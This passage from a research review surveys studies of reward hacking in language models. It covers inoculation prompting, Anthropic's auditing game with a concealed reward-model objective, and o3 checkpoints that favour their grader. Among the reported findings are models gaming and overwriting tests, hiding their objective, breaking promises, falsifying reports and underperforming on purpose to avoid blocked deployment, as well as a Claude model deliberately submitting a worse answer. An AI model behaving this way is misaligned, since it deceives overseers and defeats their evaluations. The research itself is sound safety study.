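| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2% | 1–2% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 3–4% | 4–10% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2–3% | 9–15% | 15–25% |

Most of the misalignment was therefore in one or two scenarios. The highest figure, 65%, is also hard to interpret, because the same model became somewhat more misaligned when trained on versions of the tasks that did not allow cheating. The documents made two of the four models more misaligned before they had learned to cheat.

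Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were incorrect, so honest solutions would fail, and put hints about the cheats in its prompt. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

### Telling the model that it may cheat

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or even requests the cheat, then leave it out when they use the model. Two teams published the idea in October 2025, both in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to stop models from learning the cheat itself, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also wanted to stop the cheat from leading to wider misalignment.

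Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training teaches it both features. If every training prompt includes an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish, it learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

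One can see this in the size of the training update. Suppose a model gives probability p to a cheating answer and 1 − p to an honest one, where p = σ(z) and z is a number that training can adjust. When the model learns to imitate a cheating answer, the loss is −log p, and training pushes z upwards with a strength of

1 − p

If the model would cheat 2% of the time with an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.98. If an instruction to cheat raises this to 90%, the push is 0.10. A real model has billions of parameters instead of one z, but training still has less to change when the prompt already makes cheating likely.

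This suggests choosing the instruction that makes the untrained model misbehave most. Wichers and colleagues tested this rule on several unwanted behaviours and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it prevented the model from learning it. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. When training a model not to agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

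Cheating that developers have forbidden suggests that a model is dishonest, but if they asked for it, the model is only following instructions. Tan and colleagues found that the content of an instruction determines what it stops the model from learning. When the training prompts told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, training on the *School of Reward Hacks* conversations caused much less general misalignment, but the model still learned to game its tasks. This suggests that a model can learn cheating and malice separately.

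### How much inoculation helps

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated cheaters were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. The most misaligned models in the colleague and monitoring tests were inoculated ones, but they ran this comparison on a single small model that showed little misalignment anyway.

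These results are evidence against reward-seeking as the cause of the wider misalignment. Permission to cheat doesn't change which answers earn reward, so a model should learn to seek reward just as well with permission as without it. The persona explanation predicts that permission will matter, because a character who cheats with permission isn't necessarily bad. However, a model trained with permission may still be a reward-seeker that behaves well when it sees nothing to gain from misbehaving.

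Inoculation can also reduce cheating itself. Africa and Holmes tested a version that mixes honest examples into the training data. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much a model games its task, Qwen scored 78, Gemma 81 and OLMo 44 after training on the *School of Reward Hacks* data alone. With inoculation, they scored 17, 18 and 31.

Anthropic has used inoculation to train some of its Claude models. According to Africa and Holmes, these include Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where inoculation was a backup measure.

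### What inoculation leaves behind

A model that cheats only when a prompt permits it has still learned to cheat. Africa and Holmes trained models on programming problems with answers that worked only for the visible tests. The next table shows how often the models wrote such answers to new problems.

| Model | Ordinary training, neutral prompt | Inoculated, neutral prompt | Inoculated, asked to cheat | Before training, asked to cheat |
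|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96% | 5% | 76% | 32% |
| Gemma | 99% | 5% | 80% | 97% |
| OLMo | 87% | 6% | 81% | 40% |

Inoculation made Qwen and OLMo much more willing to cheat on request than they had been at the start. Wichers and colleagues had seen a similar effect in two of the six models they tested.

Users may also set off the behaviour by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in the same unusual format as those 90 examples. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, most versions almost never identified as Hitler in normal use. But they nearly always did when that prompt was present, and sometimes when the prompt was an instruction never to adopt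 unexpected characters. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*, because the model seems aligned until something in the prompt resembles its training.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity between these internal states predicts which prompts will revive the behaviour more accurately than similarity between the prompts' texts does.

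Anthropic's models may be less prone to the problem than these examples suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions, without testing reinforcement learning itself, in models that had learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned when it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, learning from answers that included reasoning reduced the figure from 18.4% to 3.1%.

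Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type. They first teach the model what the word means, use it as the inoculation prompt, and delete it before release. When then asked to cheat on the programming problems, Qwen did so in 30% of its answers instead of 76%, but Gemma's rate fell only from 80% to 74%. Further tests suggest that the method hides the unwanted behaviour instead of removing it. On another task, an automated search with access to the models' weights found prompts that partly revived the behaviour in Gemma and OLMo.

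### Teaching a model what cheaters are like

Jose and Stastny tested whether they could inoculate a model before its training on the cheats, in case later developers did not use a special prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

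A second set of 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. Neither reading these documents nor learning to cheat changed the model's answers to ethical questions much on its own, but a model that read them and then learned to cheat gave noticeably more answers based on consequences.

This seems to be the best evidence that models can learn a persona from cheating. Preferring one theory of ethics does not help a model pass a coding test, so neither reward-seeking nor habit would lead us to expect the change. The model apparently took on the trait because it had read that cheaters have it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the first set of documents failed because the model had already learned to link cheating with bad character from far more text. They tested only one model, and different documents might have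 worked better.

### Cheating that did not spread

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that two models, GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat often without becoming misaligned in other ways. The researchers trained the models on many kinds of coding task with flawed graders, and did not use prompts or documents to tell them about the flaws. The models had to discover the cheats by trial and error, and no single cheat worked on every task.

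GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, while Kimi cheated without writing this. Both also tried to cheat much more often than before training on tasks outside their training, including the *School of Reward Hacks* exercises and a game against a strong chess program. But both scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

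Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause misalignment by reversing inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling GPT-OSS that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. If a model develops a bad character by cheating against its developers' wishes, this should have made the effect stronger. The model cheated less for a short time, then went back to cheating, and showed no sign of wider misalignment. It never mentioned the warning in its reasoning, so it may have learned to ignore it.

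The models were also inconsistent about looking for reward. In one task, a file contained the grader's code, which showed how to exploit the grader. The models seldom looked at the file, but when they did, they used the exploit successfully. In other unfamiliar tasks, they tried the first trick they came up with and gave up if it failed. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them.

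Habit explains this pattern better than a strong desire for reward, but the training also included a small penalty for long answers, which may have taught the models not to explore. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes more calculated cheating by recent systems, which reason about how someone will evaluate them and then plan a cheat in several steps. That looks more like reward-seeking, though a model can also reason its way to a familiar trick. A more informative test is to change a model's beliefs about what earns reward and see whether its behaviour follows, as researchers have done with versions of OpenAI's o3.

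### Why the results differ

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. Golechha and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 120B, which became hardly any more misaligned when their prompt described the cheats, so the two studies roughly agree about the one model they share. GPT-OSS and Kimi can still develop emergent misalignment, since both did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate insecure code.

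GPT-OSS and Kimi had extensive reasoning training before these experiments. Llama-3.3-70B and the Olmo models had not, and Anthropic's experiment started from a model that had only learned to predict text. In the discussion of Yudelson and Ivanov's study, one reader suggested that models without reasoning training are more susceptible to becoming misaligned. Another thought that earlier safety training might have weakened the link between cheating and evil. Llama fits the first suggestion better, since it became misaligned despite Meta's safety training.

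Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that telling a model about the cheats also matters. Documents about reward hacking might teach it to regard many tricks as a single trait, which it could then connect with bad character. Documents can't be essential, because the Anthropic team also found misalignment when it used only hints in prompts, as did Jose and Stastny, but the hints might have the same effect. However, GPT-OSS called its behaviour cheating without any help, so it already had the concept.

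The number of different cheats could matter too, but researchers disagree about whether more variety increases or reduces misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expected an increase, because a model that can't memorise a few cheats would have to learn something general. Yudelson and Ivanov used more variety and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model with one or two cheats may come to see itself as a cheater, while a model with many learns when to use each one. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

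Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers publish and how they test. A reader of the June study knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating, so published work may make the effect look more common than it is. Another reader asked whether Yudelson and Ivanov had tried prompts like those in training, since standard tests could miss conditional misalignment.

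Comparing these studies can't settle the question, because they differ in several ways. A more useful experiment would be to train one model on one set of tasks and change only whether the prompt describes the cheats. If Llama became misaligned only when the prompt described the cheats, the description would be part of the cause. If it became misaligned either way, differences in earlier training or in the tasks would more likely explain why GPT-OSS and Kimi did not.

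## A language model trained to please its reward model

When a model starts cheating on its own, it is hard to tell whether it is acting from habit, seeking reward or playing a character. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing the motive themselves. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from its reward model and not to reveal this goal. They then asked other researchers who didn't know about this training to find out what was wrong with the model.

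### Why reward models have biases

People can't grade every answer that a chatbot gives in training, so the grader is often a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. It usually learns from people's choices between two answers, with the same formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects. Its score for each answer is the chatbot's reward.

A reward model can learn a proxy for the same reason the mail model can learn to forward PDFs. If the answers people preferred were usually also the longer ones, a reward model can predict most of their choices from length alone. It then rewards the chatbot for padding its answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such biases to accidental correlations in the training data, for example with length or style.

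In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models were on average 22.6% less accurate at ranking it above a wrong one. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

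The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. The developers of the newer ones had tried to remove this bias, but several of these models penalised length instead, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. This did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour agreement when the user was right.

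### Planting the objective

A chatbot that writes long answers may be trying to get a high score, or it may just be in the habit of writing them. To distinguish the two, Marks and colleagues invented 52 reward model biases with little in common for Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. Others were that they favour giving countries' populations in brackets and that they penalise advice to see a doctor.

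The training of the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had three parts:

1. *Documents.* Through synthetic document fine-tuning, the researchers taught the model that reward models really have all 52 biases.
2. *Exploitation.* It then learned to exploit 47 of the biases, by imitating example answers and through reinforcement learning. The researchers never rewarded it for exploiting the other five.
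3. *Concealment.* At first, the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score. The researchers therefore trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### One objective or 52 habits

The trained model also exploited the five held-out biases. According to Anthropic, the only link between the behaviours was the model's knowledge that they all earned high scores. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain the result, because practice at putting chocolate in recipes does not prepare a model to exploit an unrelated bias.

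But the model had also read about all 52 behaviours, so it might have been imitating what it read. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. To help test the imitation explanation, they measured how often it exploited the held-out biases before and after it learned to exploit the others.

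For the second step, they sampled six answers to each prompt and counted the biases each one exploited. They paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest, then trained the model to make the first kind more likely relative to the second. This method, *direct preference optimisation*, substantially increased exploitation of the held-out biases, so reading the documents can't fully explain that behaviour.

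When the researchers instead trained Llama to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less, than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that some of the examples ignored a held-out bias where it could have applied, and that the model learned to ignore it too. If they had tested only the trained biases, this model would also have seemed to be trying to please its reward model.

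Another test introduced new biases in the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. The preference was attributed to reward models in some versions and to someone else, such as a mathematician, in others. A model that has learned to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them. The gap between the two versions grew by 11 percentage points during training for the Haiku model. For Llama, the increase was small and may have been due to chance. Even the Haiku increase seems modest for a model that is supposed to follow any preference reward models have.

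Evidence from inside the Haiku model is stronger. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. While the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, features about reward-model biases were active alongside those about cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate, whereas a simple habit of adding chocolate would not depend on them.

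The model is a reward-seeker in the sense that it acts on beliefs about what its grader likes. But it also adds chocolate to recipes for ordinary users, when no reward model is scoring it. Unless it thinks it is still in training, it is more like Kokotajlo's agent that does whatever training would have reinforced than the one that tries to get reinforced.

### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams of researchers. Three teams could also search a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers showed each one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with access to the data identified the objective and the biases, but the fourth did not.

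The teams collected several kinds of evidence:

- *Conversation* revealed many odd habits, but the model gave innocent reasons for them, for example that chocolate adds depth of flavour to sushi.
- *Self-ratings* were more suggestive. The model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- *Prefilling* means writing the start of the model's answer for it. When the auditors began a private note about what the answer should leave out, the model sometimes continued that it must not mention reward models.
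- *Features* led the fastest team to the answer after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that responded to training documents about reward-model biases.

The key step was finding those documents, which made up a very small part of the data. A team could then read the list of biases or ask the model what it knew about them.

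Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence turned up the documents just as well as the fastest team's search using features. The team's success was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that features can reveal what is hidden in a model. Features had an advantage when the auditor knew only about the odd behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe produced more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe pointed to the biases.

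### Finding the objective without the training data

Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods reliably, and human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent with similar tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used the game to develop it.

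Real developers may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model, so auditors may need to find the problem without one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. With this tool but no access to the training data, an AI auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so auditors have to check them by other means.

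Researchers have had more success finding the behaviours than the objective behind them. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the Llama version with the original on ordinary web text, looking for words that training had made more likely. These words pointed to about a third of the 52 biases. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of weights to make other models describe their own behaviour, then added these weights to the Llama version. The model then reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

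A related method did get the model to mention its reward model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained extra weights that make a model review its last answer as a more honest character. The reviews were 96% accurate at telling whether an answer exploited one of the biases. An ordinary Llama was 72% accurate when reading the same answers, so some of the cheating could be detected from the answers alone. But in one review the character explained that it had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favours this, a reason an outsider could not have known. The instructions told the character what kind of misconduct to look for, so the method is less suited to discovering misconduct that no one already suspects.

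An audit's success also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models that each hid one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. Averaged across tools, an AI auditor succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It succeeded 22% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind. Marks and colleagues may therefore have made their model easier to audit by training it on documents.

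Even a model that does not hide its objective can escape an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher who read transcripts from an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the auditor's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them.

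### Learning to reward hack by reading about it

Marks and colleagues combined training on documents with training on the behaviour itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues had tested the effect of documents alone in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). They wrote one set of documents saying that Claude always reward hacks when it can and another saying that it never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

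The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then tested them on tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, which a model could make more persuasive by hiding the phone's faults. The table gives results for the largest of a series of internal models and for a version of Haiku. It also shows how often the models reasoned about getting reward in notes they had been told nobody would monitor.

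| Model and measure | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

After reading the "never hacks" documents, the largest model reasoned about reward more often but cheated less. Some of these documents said that following the user's intent was the best way to get reward. A model can therefore think about reward and still behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

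The "always hacks" documents also made Haiku more likely to try to overwrite the tests that graded its code, though it did so in only 0.09% of cases, up from 0.02%. Hu and colleagues then applied several kinds of training like those Anthropic uses for its products. All of them reduced test overwriting to about zero, and all but one removed the increase in deception. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance. Some models also still flattered users' political views more than before.

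In another experiment, researchers first trained the models to be helpful, after which the models hardly ever reasoned about reward. The researchers then rewarded them for both honest solutions and cheats. All the models cheated more, but those trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The helpfulness training had hidden most of the documents' effect, but the documents still influenced what the models learned later.

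Hu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They put all the documents, around 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), at the end of the first stage of training, which made the claims far more prominent than they would be in ordinary data.

### What a planted objective can show

Marks and colleagues set out to create a model with the goal of pleasing its reward model, so their success does not show how often ordinary training would produce one. They gave the model a list of biases and rewarded it for acting on most of them. In ordinary training, a chatbot whose reward model favours long, confident answers may just learn to write that way, without the goal of pleasing the reward model. Anthropic calls the audit a toy model of misalignment. The audits may also be too easy, since narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model.

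Some of these conditions exist in ordinary training. Reward models have real biases, researchers publish papers about them, and later language models may be trained on those papers. Hu and colleagues think more capable models might pick up such effects from ordinary data.

The experiment shows that a language model can combine something it has only read about its grader with a tendency learned from reward, and then exploit biases it was never rewarded for exploiting. It also shows that such a model can learn to give innocent explanations for its behaviour. To find out whether the objective of pleasing the reward model arises without anyone planting it, researchers have to test models from ordinary training, such as versions of OpenAI's o3.

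## OpenAI o3 checkpoints that sided with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether ordinary training had made o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, seek reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tested four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. The later checkpoints were more inclined to do what they believed the grader would reward, even if they had learned that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted something else.

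A model that serves its grader behaves like one that serves its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these two kinds of model apart, the researchers had to make the grader and the developers disagree, which they did by changing what the model believed about each.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The first tests used harmless choices of coding style. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The other choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between two ways of handling errors. Neither style is the correct one, so a model has little reason to change its style except to please someone. The test has four steps:

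1. *Write two sets of documents.* In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. In the other, the grader rewards loops and leadership wants comprehensions.
2. *Train two copies of the model.* Each copy learns from one set, which contains about 9,200 invented memos, articles and papers. Half the text is about the grader and half is about leadership.
3. *Give both copies the same tasks.* The prompts do not mention anyone's preferences.
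4. *Measure the gap.* This is the share of answers with comprehensions from the first copy, minus the share from the second.

The next table shows how the gap would come out for three kinds of model, with invented figures.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them | Comprehensions when leadership wants them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows leadership | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
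| Has a habit of writing comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In other versions of the documents, the grader's rival was the users of language models or a fictional EU law.

The test includes a rival because an earlier test that described only one party's preferences had failed. In that test, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want it to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about users might assume that users like whatever the grader rewards. It can't easily assume this after reading that users want the opposite.

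The documents describe each party's preferences but never show an AI model acting on them, so a copy that changes its style is not just imitating behaviour it has read about. Such imitation could explain some of what Marks and colleagues' model did.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may suspect a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated them in the user's message to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model favoured the grader over its two rivals by 19 and 40 points. When they added a one-line label that mentioned a "subtle bug", it favoured the rivals by 9 and 5 points.

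### Checking the test on models with known objectives

To check that the test didn't always produce a gap in the grader's favour, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

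On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on average. GPT-OSS had leaned towards the grader from the start, and the training moved it towards users on all four kinds of task. The test therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which side it favours. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, this could distort any single measurement, but it would not explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next.

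Redwood Research provided Højmark and colleagues with two models, versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that had already learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. The table gives each model's gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three rivals.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 points | 86 points |
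| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had already formed the impression that GPT-OSS took to seeking reward faster and more openly than Kimi.

Redwood's GPT-OSS seems to have learned something more general about pleasing graders. Tricks for passing tests do not include building lists in whatever way the grader prefers, and the documents never mentioned the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov, by contrast, concluded that their own cheating versions of GPT-OSS and Kimi had mostly learned a collection of tricks. The evidence that Redwood's Kimi learned something more general is much weaker, and on one of the other kinds of task its gap did not clearly grow.

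### The trend during o3's training

The researchers made 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of rivals and both directions. They ran these copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten involved a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring program, but only the style of the code counted towards the result.

For these comparisons, they measured the gap in log-odds. If the two copies use a style in shares p and q of their answers, the gap is

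ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

On this scale, the difference between 90% and 99% is 2.4, while the difference between 50% and 59% is only 0.36. The scale accounts for how little room a model has to use a style more when it already uses it 90% of the time. The results also held when the researchers used plain percentages.

Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three rivals. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the grader's average gap grew at essentially 100% for each rival. This figure accounts for chance in the answers they sampled, but not for differences between training runs, and they studied only one run.

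The rise also varied by task. It was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose. On a set of 133 programming exercises, evidence of a rise was weak for all three rivals. The probability of a rise was above 95% in 20 of the 30 comparisons from the ten tasks with dilemmas.

Better memory of the documents may explain why later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could say what the grader preferred, but the later ones mentioned it more often while working. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled someone's preferences correctly. The overall rise remained, but little data was left. On the ten tasks with dilemmas, at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers qualified. The rise also appeared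 among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning did not explain it.

It is less clear that the models were choosing the grader over users, leadership or EU law, because their reasoning hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted or what EU law required. In one example, the latest checkpoint recalled that the grader rewarded single quotation marks and used them, but did not recall that leadership wanted double ones. The model was seeking reward, but it was not knowingly going against its developers.

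### Breaking a promise to finish the task

Another experiment gave the model a more serious choice. The model had to write a program, but it needed administrator rights to use the editing tool. A supervisor would grant these rights only if the model promised never to use that tool. The model could keep its promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task.

This time, one set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise, in about 300 attempts each.

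| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. It then usually kept its promise, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. In both cases, it followed the grader's preference over leadership's.

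At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of who wanted it. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage.

The same copies also took a test in which the model faces a penalty unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Again, beliefs about the grader made little difference at the early checkpoint but a large difference at the late one.

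In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeds, and it considered admitting that it could not finish. But it reasoned that the grader's tests would then fail, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers picked their transcripts by hand, so this one does not show how often the model reasoned this way. The percentages also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training.

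### Reasons for caution about the method

When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not do so more consistently. When the preferences were in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint was more suspicious of tests, and they found it was worse at following instructions in general, which is a plausible explanation. However, they rejected the prompt-based results partly because these did not show the rise they expected, so their two methods do not independently support the same conclusion.

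The method also took a lot of adjustment to get working. If a new model shows no gap, the model may not seek reward, or the documents may not have worked on it. Training on millions of words of invented text could also change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about graders, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after this training.

A more capable model might realise that the documents are false. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found only one, in an answer from a model trained to reward hack, but a model could have doubts without expressing them. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works partly because developers do not yet use it in training. If they did, models might learn to distrust such documents.

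### Reasoning about graders without invented documents

The o3 checkpoints also reasoned about graders when nobody had given them false beliefs. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and the late checkpoint answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this kind of behaviour, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

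Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when this is not part of the scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does.

During the run, the share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for safety rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. It never wrote this on difficult engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense became more common on those too. In one safety test, metagaming increased even though the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

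The model's incentives affected how much it reasoned about being in an evaluation. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told it that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, and this reasoning increased over the course of training. It did not increase when they told the model that a low score would prevent deployment.

The later stages of training, including safety training, had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late checkpoint and the released o3. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had learned to keep its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from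 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of cases.

In everyday use, metagaming seems to be rare. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of conversations.

A model that thinks about its grader may still ignore the grader's preferences, and its reasoning seldom makes its motive clear. In the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers says that the transcripts fit many mutually exclusive explanations of the model's behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar problem, in which the model guesses what its testers want it to think they want. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they do.

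Other developers' models think about graders as well. Højmark and colleagues describe several findings from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published with its Claude models in 2026:

- *Claude Mythos Preview* gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
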